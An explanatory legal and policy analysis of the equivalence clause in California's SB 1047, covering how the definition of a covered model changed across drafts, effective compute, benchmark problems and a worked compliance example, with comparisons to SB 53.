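# Capability-equivalence clauses in California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

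## The two bills and the 10^26 threshold

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of very large artificial intelligence models, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, a narrower successor, became law in 2025. Both bills put duties on the companies that build certain AI models, defined chiefly as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model above this threshold was a "covered model" in SB 1047 and is a "frontier model" in SB 53.

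For its first four months, SB 1047 also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if it was trained with less computation. The bill did not name this provision; "equivalence clause" is a descriptive label. The provision was meant to compensate for a weakness in the 10^26 threshold.

### From one bill to the other

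Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, according to the annotated copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 2, and the full Senate passed it on May 21, as the law firm Orrick (2024) reported. The bill then went to the Assembly, where LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22. The June amendments removed the equivalence clause and added a requirement that a covered model take more than $100 million worth of computing to train. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected, among other things, to a law aimed only at the largest and most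 expensive models.

SB 53 was introduced on January 7, 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes. It took effect in January 2026. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that on September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on kill switches and mandatory independent verification. SB 1047 had provisions on both shutdown and outside audits.

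### What a developer over the line had to do

The final version of SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

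SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a reprint of a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own risk management and government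 bodies checking their claims.

SB 53's maximum penalties are lower than those proposed in SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation with SB 1047's fines of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's first fine could have reached $10 million.

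Under either bill, a developer with no model above the threshold has none of these duties. Wiener relied on this point when critics raised the burden on start-ups. In a statement that CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces, he said the bill would affect a "very small handful" of developers and promised that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have no new duties. Whether that promise held depended on the definition of a covered model, which is why those few lines drew so much criticism.

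### Counting operations

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model works through data. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which the bills count as "integer or floating-point operations" (a floating-point number is a computer's way of storing a number with a decimal point). One such operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

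The total is easy to confuse with a speed, because engineers also rate hardware by operations per second. SB 1047 used both measures. It defined a computing cluster, the linked machines on which developers train models, as having a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a third of that speed, it would need about five weeks. The threshold depends only on the total, so a model trained for a year on a slow cluster can have the same count as one trained for a week on a fast cluster.

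SB 53 adds a rule that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on new data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one long training process into stages.

The threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more FLOP perform better on average. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2 hearing, quotes a statement by Wiener that the average performance of AI models is predictably related to the computation used to train them.

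Another advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training. SB 1047's duties began at that stage, when there is no model to test, but a developer already knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, and can calculate the total from that. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it considers new definitions, to take into account whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because the developer holds the records of the training run. An outsider who knows the hardware and the dates can still make an estimate.

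Wiener's statement also includes the main reservation, that performance on any individual task tends to rise with compute less predictably than average performance does. The harms in SB 1047 come from particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and average performance is only a limited guide to any one of them. The bill allowed for this by treating compute as a reason to test a model. Under the March 2024 draft, a developer was exempt from many of the bill's safeguards if it could reasonably rule out that its covered model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.

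### Where 10^26 came from

California took the 10^26 figure from Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models with possible military or other dangerous uses. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

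The order left the Secretary to define which models fell under this duty and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept 10^26 for models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), but raised the networking speed in the test for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

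President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, California therefore wrote into statute a threshold that the federal government had adopted provisionally and then dropped with the rest of the order. Trump signed a later order on June 2, 2026, that takes a different approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process that selects models by their cyber capabilities, followed by a voluntary government review before release.

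Wiener also had reasons for the figure beyond consistency with federal policy. In his statement to the Judiciary Committee, he said the largest models trained so far had used only about 10^25 FLOP. He said safety testing by developers and independent auditors suggested that those models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that substantially larger ones might. He argued that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing, so it was "prudent and reasonable" to test models above 10^26 FLOP before deployment.

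Wiener's argument is modest. He took the largest known models, which seemed safe enough, and set the threshold one power of ten above them, without claiming that anything in particular happens at 10^26. Most of his reasoning would have supported 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 equally well. It also depends on its date, since "larger than any model trained today" referred to the spring of 2024. The committee's own analysis blurred this a little by giving GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of the frontier models on which the bill focused, although on Wiener's figures no model yet trained exceeded the threshold. The bill's supporters were deliberately regulating the next generation of models, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee outright that models of this size did not yet publicly exist.

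### Why a fixed number drifts

The amount of performance that a given quantity of compute buys is not constant. Researchers find better training methods and better data, and the same number of operations then yields a better model. This is algorithmic efficiency. To compare models from different years, one can convert each model's training compute into the amount that a base year's methods would have needed for the same performance. The result is called effective compute, and in the simplest case the conversion is a multiplication:

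effective compute = efficiency relative to the base year × training compute

Take 2024 as the base year, and suppose that methods later become twice as efficient. A developer who spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP then gets what 10^26 FLOP bought in 2024, because 2 × 5 × 10^25 = 10^26. In effective compute the new model is at the threshold. In the FLOP that the law counts, it is only halfway there, and its developer has no duties. After a second doubling, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP is enough. (A single multiplier is a simplification, since a new method may help a great deal with programming and hardly at all with chemistry.)

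After training efficiency doubles once, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP performs as well as one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP using 2024 methods. After a second doubling, it performs as well as one trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The capability that corresponds to the threshold therefore keeps rising even though the text of the law stays the same, and developers can train increasingly capable models without coming under the law.

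Whether that is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to monitor whichever models are currently the most advanced, it matters little that the threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models over time. It may even be too low, because the leading developers also buy more compute each year. But Wiener's argument was about specific dangers. A model capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon can do so whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or a quarter of that. A fixed threshold therefore misses some dangerous models, and it misses more as training methods improve.

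A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In 2024, the Judiciary Committee described 10^26 FLOP as out of reach for all but a handful of entities, but as chips improve and budgets grow, more developers can afford it, and a model just over the threshold may be much less capable than the leading ones. The law can then cover an ordinary model trained inefficiently and miss a more capable one trained efficiently. The legislature openly accepts part of this risk in SB 53's opening findings, where it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it may then need to pass another law.

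In the spring of 2024, a coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote against SB 1047, predicting that compute thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that the legislature would have to change the law again. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also took the concern seriously that spring, citing rapid gains in training efficiency, and presented the equivalence clause as the bill's answer. The clause fixed the performance standard at its 2024 level and let the number of operations fall.

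## What the clause said in each draft

SB 1047 would have put its definition of "covered model" into California's Business and Professions Code as Section 22602(f). LegiScan lists six texts of the bill from its time in the Senate, and the definition changed twice across them. On March 20, 2024, Wiener rewrote the equivalence clause. On April 8, the Senate deleted two words from the separate compute test, which set a threshold of more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition then stayed the same until June 5, when the Assembly replaced the equivalence clause with a cost test.

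| Text | Raw-compute test | Equivalence clause |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 (introduced) | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024" | Expected to have "similar performance" on common benchmarks; a low score on one benchmark does not take a model out |
| March 20 | No change | Enough training compute to expect performance similar to or greater than that of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024 |
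| April 8 | "in 2024" deleted | No change |
| April 16, April 30, May 16 | No change | No change |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP, worth more than $100 million | Deleted |

### February 7: similar performance by any means

The bill as introduced put both tests in one sentence. It covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks commonly used for "state-of-the-art foundation models". Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, and a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.

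The sentence does not specify what a model must be similar to. The natural reading is the model just mentioned, one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. But a reader could also take the comparison from the end of the sentence, in which case a model would count when it was about as good as the best models of its own day. The difference between these readings grows quickly, because a standard fixed at 2024 becomes easier to meet every year, while a standard that follows the best models only ever covers the leaders and those close behind them.

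On either reading, a model's own training compute did not matter under the February equivalence clause. A start-up planning to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, one percent of the threshold, would have been planning a covered model if it had good reason to expect scores like those of a 10^26 FLOP model, whether the scores came from better data, a new training method or anything else. The clause also required "similar" performance rather than "similar or greater", so, taken literally, it excluded models far better than the standard, surely unintentionally.

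A separate paragraph also covered models that fell "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but had "otherwise similar general capability". This was probably meant to prevent evasion, since a developer can lower a model's score on one test by keeping the relevant material out of its training data. But the drafting was loose. The bill set no threshold on any benchmark, and its only number, 10^26, is not a benchmark score. It left such matters to "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations", but the wording doesn't make clear whether they would pick the benchmarks or decide which scores were similar.

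The bill also used these benchmarks to release some developers from most of its duties. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if its covered model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that already had such a determination, or than a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". One high score was therefore enough to rule out this exemption, although one low score did not take a model out of the definition of a covered model. By April 8, the bill also required that the new model not have greater general capability than the comparison model.

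The comparison with a non-covered model would seldom have helped a developer whose model was covered through the equivalence clause. If the clause worked as intended, non-covered models were not expected to reach the 2024 standard, so a model that did reach it was very unlikely to score lower than one of them on everything. The comparison could have helped a developer planning an inefficient model that would use over 10^26 FLOP and still perform unimpressively.

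### March 20: compute comes back in

Wiener rewrote the clause himself in March. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records the changes as author's amendments, made thirteen days before the bill's first hearing. He removed the single-benchmark paragraph and the reference to standard-setting organizations, added the missing half of the comparison, and restored compute to the test. The clause now covered a model if its developer trained it with computing power "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as, or better than, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

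Symbols make the change easier to see. Let P(C, t) stand for the benchmark performance that a developer could expect from C FLOP of training with the methods of year t. The 2024 reference level, meaning the performance that 10^26 FLOP would have bought in 2024, is then P(10^26, 2024). In February, on the natural reading, a model counted under the equivalence clause if

its expected performance ≈ P(10^26, 2024),

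however much compute went into it. From March 20 it counted if

P(C, t) ≥ P(10^26, 2024),

give or take the margin that "similar" allows. If the methods of year t are E times as efficient as those of 2024, that condition is the same as

C ≥ 10^26 ÷ E.

The March clause was in substance an effective-compute threshold, although the bill did not use the term. Effective compute, E × C, always has to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the actual compute required falls as methods improve. With methods ten times as efficient as those of 2024, it falls to 10^25 FLOP, which was Wiener's figure for the largest models anyone had trained by that spring.

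It is less clear whose methods set the value of E. Suppose the start-up with the 10^24 FLOP model plans to train it on the answers of a much larger model, a technique known as distillation. The start-up's model counts under the February text. Under the March text, whether it counts depends on the meaning of "sufficiently large". If the developer must take its own training method into account, 10^24 FLOP is enough to expect the performance, and the model counts. E then varies from one training run to another, and the clause comes close to the pure capability test that it replaced. If the developer should instead consider the performance that much compute ordinarily produces, 10^24 FLOP is far too little and the model does not count.

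The wording fits both readings. The reading based on ordinary methods gives "sufficiently large" more meaning, since a requirement that a model could meet through any clever training recipe would hardly be about size. But that reading would also have excluded surprisingly capable small models, which a capability clause is meant to cover.

Most people who described the clause that spring left out its compute requirement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the March wording in full in its analysis, but the opening summary mentioned only models with similar performance on common benchmarks, which is nearly the February version. Wiener did the same on April 23. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), he told senators that the bill applied at 10^26 FLOP "or a system of similar capability". He added that such a system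 would cost over $100 million to train, a figure not yet in the bill. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on sb 1047*, said that a model under 10^26 FLOP fell outside the definition only if nobody expected it to match the 2024 performance of models above that threshold.

None of these summaries is wrong if E belongs to the individual training run. But they suggest that even the clause's author thought of it as a rule about capability that used compute to predict capability.

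### What the clause was for

The Judiciary Committee saw the clause as the bill's response to gains in training efficiency. It said the goal was to keep models "powerful enough to cause critical harms" covered by the bill as the metrics for setting thresholds advanced.

That goal is about harm, but the clause was about general performance at the level of 2024. The two coincide only if the ability to cause critical harm begins at roughly that level, which nobody had shown. The clause extended Wiener's precautionary case for the 10^26 threshold: if a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 was worth testing, so was any later model that performed as well. It made no allowance for what developers might learn in the meantime, so even if testing showed that models at the 2024 level were harmless, they would still have been covered models, and their developers would have had to rely on the exemption.

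The definition covered any model that met "either" test, so the equivalence clause could only add models to the bill's coverage. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was covered however poorly it performed.

### The stray "in 2024"

In March, Wiener moved the comparison into its own paragraph and gave it its own date. The raw-compute test kept the old date and still read "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024". In the February draft, "in 2024" had dated the model to which others had to be similar, but after March 20 it served no purpose.

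A literal reading would have confined the raw-compute test to models trained during 2024. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would not have met it. A bill that California's legislature passes in late summer ordinarily takes effect on the following January 1, so the 10^26 test would have applied only to training runs from before the law was in force, even though SB 1047's duties began before training.

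The equivalence clause would still have covered most large models, because a developer who spends more than 10^26 FLOP with methods at least as good as those of 2024 can expect to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. But every developer, however large, would have needed a judgment about expected performance where a count of operations should have been enough, and a company that used a great deal of compute badly could have argued that the bill didn't apply to its model. If the words had still been in the bill on June 5, when the equivalence clause disappeared, the literal text would have covered no model trained after 2024. A court would probably have looked for a way around that result.

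The Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote to its analysis that the words had remained through earlier amendments by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The committee approved the bill with amendments by nine votes to none on April 2, and the April 8 text omitted the words.

### From April 16 to June 5

The next amendments, in the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), left the definition of a covered model and its two tests unchanged. Among other changes, they renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made the assessment before training optional. A developer "may" determine whether its model qualifies, where earlier texts had "shall".

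The clause kept the same wording from April 8 until the Legislature removed it on June 5, about eight weeks later. California prints the words an amendment deletes beside the words it adds, and the definition struck out on June 5 matches the April 16 definition word for word. The May 16 version therefore had the same definition. The April 30 version could have differed only if the Senate had changed the definition and then changed it back within about two weeks.

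### The settled wording, part by part

In that form, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or less was a covered model if it met one long condition, whose parts served different purposes.

The words "could reasonably be expected" set an objective test, which depended on what a sensible developer would predict and not on what the actual developer hoped or feared. The phrase "was trained" in the same sentence fits a prediction badly, because a developer deciding whether the law applied to a planned model would have had to read it as "will be trained". A model that performed worse than reasonably expected would still have counted, though its developer could then have tested it and claimed the exemption. The literal wording did not cover a model that performed far better than anyone had reason to expect, but it would have covered the next model built the same way, since that performance would no longer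 have been a surprise.

The expectation had to rest on training compute. The definition of a covered model did not mention "posttraining modifications", the bill's term for anything that changes a model's abilities after training, such as further training, access to tools or data, or the removal of safeguards. A developer did have to allow for these changes when judging whether a model was hazardous. If a model could reach the 2024 reference level only with a search engine and other software attached, its training compute alone did not support the expectation, so on a plain reading the clause did not cover it. The bill classed the model and software together as a "derivative model" and placed its main duties on developers of non-derivative models.

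The February draft counted only similar performance. The new wording, "similar or greater performance", also covered models that performed better. The word "similar" still extended the clause to models slightly below the 2024 reference level, but the bill didn't specify how far below. Some margin was sensible, because two models can differ by a few points on a benchmark for reasons as small as the phrasing of the questions. However, a developer whose model was near the line would not have known whether the clause covered it.

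The equivalence clause would have done very little without the date. A developer in 2027 would have compared its model with one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2027, and a model trained with less compute could have matched that only if its developer used better methods than its competitors. The clause therefore depended on the same two words that would have caused the raw-compute test to expire.

The benchmark model did not yet exist when Wiener wrote the clause, and the clause's wording did not pick out a single model. A 2024 training run of 10^27 FLOP would also have been "greater than 10^26", and it would have set a much higher standard. The sensible reading uses the bottom of the range, because the clause was meant to supplement a threshold at exactly that point. Even then, the standard depends on when in 2024 the model was trained, because developers had better methods in December than in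 January.

Finally, performance meant scores on benchmarks commonly used to measure the "general performance" of state-of-the-art foundation models. "State-of-the-art" described the models that people used the benchmarks for, and the date set the level that a model had to reach. In March, Wiener added the word "general" and deleted the single-benchmark paragraph. The new word partly replaced that paragraph, because a model that did badly on one test could still match the 2024 reference level overall. It also narrowed the clause. A specialized model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP might design proteins better than any general model of 2024, and so come close to one of the harms that the bill was about, but the clause would not have covered it if it did not score well on general tests. The text no longer mentioned standard-setting organizations, and the Judiciary Committee asked who would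 decide which general tests counted.

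## How a developer would have judged whether a model matched

SB 1047's duties began before training, so a company planning a model below 10^26 FLOP would have had to decide before training it whether the equivalence clause applied. The bill set out no procedure for this. In practice, the company would have had to estimate its compute, forecast the model's benchmark scores, work out the 2024 reference level and compare the forecast with it.

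The developer would also have made this judgment alone. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for the April 2 hearing, lists the division's tasks, including reviewing annual certifications, issuing safety guidance and advising the Attorney General. It does not list deciding whether a planned model was a covered model. The Attorney General could have disputed the developer's judgment later, in court.

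Under the April 16 text, a developer that wrongly but in good faith claimed a limited duty exemption would have stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This rule did not protect a developer that had wrongly decided its model wasn't a covered model, because that developer had never claimed an exemption. It would have had to show that its original forecast was reasonable, so a company whose model was near the threshold would have wanted to keep dated records of its calculations.

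### Estimating the compute

This is the easiest step. Suppose the company plans to run 10,000 chips for 87 days, each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, and the whole system achieves 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Eighty-seven days is about 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, so the total is

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.5 × 10^6 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company can check this against the model's design. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 200 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) operations, which is again 3 × 10^25.

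The text specified the unit of compute and required counting the total, but it did not define when training ends. The April draft defined "fine tuning" as training on new data after a model "has finished its initial training", and it included "additional training" among "posttraining modifications". Developers now often follow the initial run with a long stage of reinforcement learning, which can raise scores a great deal. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company is far below the raw-compute threshold whether or not that stage counts. Whether it counts matters more under the equivalence clause, because the company needs to know whether to forecast the model's scores after its initial run or the scores of the finished model.

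The problem was harder for operators of computing clusters, whom the bill required to run checks on any customer whose use of compute "would be sufficient to train a covered model". An operator could have applied the raw-compute test by watching for 10^26 FLOP, but under the equivalence clause a smaller amount was sufficient if the customer's methods were good enough. Operators don't normally see their customers' methods, and the bill didn't specify what they should assume.

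### Choosing the tests and forecasting the scores

A company cannot forecast scores until it knows which tests to use. After March, the bill referred only to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure general performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who determines which benchmarks those are. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice".

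The coalition complained about the definition as a whole, but its complaint applies mainly to the equivalence clause, because a count of operations is about as certain as a legal test can be. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's other objection, that compute thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The equivalence clause was an attempt to address that second objection, and was less clear as a result.

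Wiener promised the committee that he would work to clarify how to determine which models the bill would include. The Assembly removed the clause in June before anyone had answered the committee's question. The bill's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that Wiener was working with developers to keep tests "minimally burdensome". It was referring to the safety tests that a developer would run on a covered model, not the benchmarks that decided whether the model was covered.

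A published list of benchmarks would have addressed the committee's concern, but a company near the threshold could then have aimed to score below it. That is a fair reason not to list the tests in a bill, though it doesn't explain why nobody had the job of choosing them.

Once it had chosen its tests, the company could have forecast the model's score in the usual way, by training several small models with the planned method, perhaps at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, plotting their scores against compute, and extending the curve to 3 × 10^25. The result is a range, and the legal wording matters most when that range includes the reference level. Suppose the company forecasts a score of 80 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the reference level is 83. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 27 percent chance of reaching 83. If "similar" performance allows a margin of two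 points, the model only has to reach 81, and the chance is about 42 percent.

The text supports either answer to whether such a model could "reasonably be expected" to match. The company's lawyer would argue that the reasonable expectation is 80, which is too low. The state's lawyer would argue that a 42 percent chance is enough, because "could" is weaker than "would".

### Finding the 2024 reference level

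The comparison model did not exist when Wiener wrote the clause, though Politico's Eric He thought developers could build one within a year (*As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, 2024). If a company trained one before the end of 2024, outsiders might not have known, because developers often keep their compute totals private.

The clause compared a new model with "an artificial intelligence model" trained above the threshold in 2024. Taken literally, "an" means that matching any one such model is enough. If a company had used more than 10^26 FLOP that year to train a poor model, any new model would only have had to match that model's scores to meet the clause.

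Brian Chau, who campaigned against the bill, read the clause about as broadly as its words allow, as covering models that matched on any of several unspecified benchmarks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the bill a good-faith effort, replied that the text meant the result one would expect from a state-of-the-art training run of that size in 2024, not the abilities of any particular model. He argued that the clause would obviously still have meant something if nobody had released a model above the threshold that year. He added that if the makers of Falcon, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, had trained a 10^26 FLOP model no better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of 2022, nobody would take that as lowering the standard for everyone else.

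Mowshowitz conceded that the wording was technically ambiguous. He suggested amending it to state that the standard was what one could reasonably have expected from that much compute in 2024, and to give the exact date, December 31 if that was what the drafters meant.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about what the text means. Courts try to avoid readings that make a provision empty or absurd, and a standard set by the weakest real model would have been one or the other, depending on which models companies trained. But his reading sets the standard by a hypothetical model, which can't be tested as a real one could. To estimate its performance, a developer would have had to take 2024 models whose compute it knew, most of them at around 10^25 FLOP or less, and extend their trend to 10^26.

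A leading developer could have taken the starting points for that curve from its own records. A start-up would have had to rely on published results and outside estimates of its rivals' compute. If the best methods of 2024 were secret, its reference level would have been too low. It might then have concluded that its model matched when it did not, and unnecessarily taken on the duties of a covered model's developer.

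Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* used a simpler test, whether a developer could be "reasonably sure your model will be 2024 state of the art". This is easier to apply, because the best models released in 2024 are available for comparison, but it differs slightly from the bill's test. If the best model of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a new model could equal it and still perform worse than a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have.

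### Benchmarks that stop working

The clause set the performance level at that of 2024 but didn't specify which tests to use. By 2026, a developer would have had to choose between older tests that 2024 models had scores on and newer tests that many of those models had no scores on.

Old tests distinguish poorly between good models, because their scores bunch together near the top. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only a few points higher than GPT-4. A hypothetical 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 would presumably have scored in the narrow range between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On this test, a model well below the 2024 reference level and a model far above it would both have had "similar" performance, so the clause would have covered more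 models than its drafters probably intended.

Newer tests separate current models better, but a developer cannot look up how a 2024 model did on a test written in 2026. The journalist Alex Wilkins, who ran into this problem when he compared GPT-5 with its predecessors, told Obsolete that comparing models directly across several years was hard because many of the old benchmarks had fallen out of use. A developer could have run 2024 models on the new tests to link the two scales, much as statisticians link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. This works only while the old models remain available, and each link adds some error.

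The bill also didn't say when a benchmark had to be "commonly used". The more natural reading seems to be at the time of the forecast, in which case the tests would have changed every year or two while the level they were supposed to measure stayed the same. If the bill meant 2024, developers would have had to use tests that no longer measured much.

Test questions also leak into training data, because people post popular questions and their answers online and later models train on those pages. Questions from 2024 have had two more years to leak into the training data of a 2026 model than into that of a 2024 model, so the newer model may do better on the old tests without being more capable. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of a score comes from leakage, because they cannot search the training data. Like saturation, leakage would have made a smaller, newer model look more like a match than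 it was. A careful developer could have removed the leaked questions from its data and lowered its forecast for an honest reason.

### What training compute does not predict

From March on, the clause depended on what a reasonable person would expect from a given amount of training compute. But benchmark scores also depend on what developers do later. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* lists some of the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including that GPT-5 can search the web and run code. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the newsletter, this version performs at PhD level on mathematics, coding and science tasks on which GPT-4 was far below expert level. A developer who had fitted a curve to models trained the way GPT-4 was, and used it to predict the score of a larger run, would have missed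 much of this.

Some of the gain comes from using more computing each time the model runs, without extra training. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 40 percent of its attempts. If the tester gives it five independent attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them works, the success rate is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. The bill did not say how many attempts a model should get on a benchmark, how long it could work or whether it could use tools.

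The clause also did not specify whether the 2024 model should be tested with the same 2026 software as the new model. Giving the software to both models raises the 2024 reference level, while giving it only to the new model makes that model appear to match partly because of work unrelated to its training compute. Testing both models without tools and with the same number of attempts fits the clause best, but a tester cannot remove the effects of reinforcement learning, because it changes the weights themselves.

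### A 3 × 10^25 FLOP model planned for 2026

Suppose the company has picked five tests and made its estimates as well as it can. The scores here are invented.

| Test | 2024 reference level | Forecast for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88 | 86 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 78 |
| Programming | 55 | 66 |
| Recall of obscure facts | 50 | 36 |
| Less common languages | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 66.6 | 67.2 |

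Uneven results like these are common. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that GPT-5 advanced on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on two sets of reasoning puzzles, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 came first on a benchmark of research and analysis, but its lead was smaller than the margin of error.

Under the February text, the model's 3 × 10^25 FLOP would not have mattered. The company would have compared scores and then applied the single-benchmark paragraph, under which one low score would not have excluded the model. But this model has two clear shortfalls and a slight one, and the paragraph did not specify whether several low scores could exclude a model. The mathematics score raises a different problem, since 78 is hardly "similar" to 60. A company reading the text for its purpose would probably have concluded that the model was covered, mostly because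 its abilities were similar overall.

The March text covered the higher mathematics score with the words "or greater", and its standard was general performance, which suggests some kind of average. Averaged over all five tests, the new model is slightly ahead. Without mathematics, it falls behind the reference level, 64.5 to 68.3. Without the test of obscure facts, it leads by 75 to 70.8. The bill gave no weights for the tests, and the company's choice of tests could have decided whether the model matched.

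The March version of the bill also made compute relevant again. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match one trained with 10^26 in 2024, training methods would have to be about 3.3 times as efficient as they were in 2024, which over two years means doubling roughly every 14 months. In this example, however, efficiency has improved by more than 3.3 times for mathematics and programming and by less for the other three tests, so the company has no single figure to use in the calculation. If the clause referred to ordinary methods, the company would also have needed to know whether its rivals' models had improved just as unevenly across the same tests.

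The model would probably have met the bill's "similar" standard, since the averages are close on most choices of tests, and a cautious company would have treated it as covered. The company could then have looked for an exemption before training, but the model would have had to score lower than a suitable comparison model on every relevant benchmark. Its 78 in mathematics rules that out if the comparison model is at the 2024 reference level. The company would therefore have had to put the bill's safeguards in place, train the model and test it for hazardous capabilities before it could claim the exemption.

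## Why critics said the clause would come to cover everything

The equivalence clause probably covered the model in the last example, even though the company planned to use less than a third of the threshold compute. A few years later, the clause might also have covered a model trained with a hundredth of the threshold compute. The clause fixed the reference level at its 2024 value while training methods kept improving, and the bill gave no agency the power to raise it. Critics concluded that rules written for a handful of very large developers would in time apply to start-ups, academics and people working at home.

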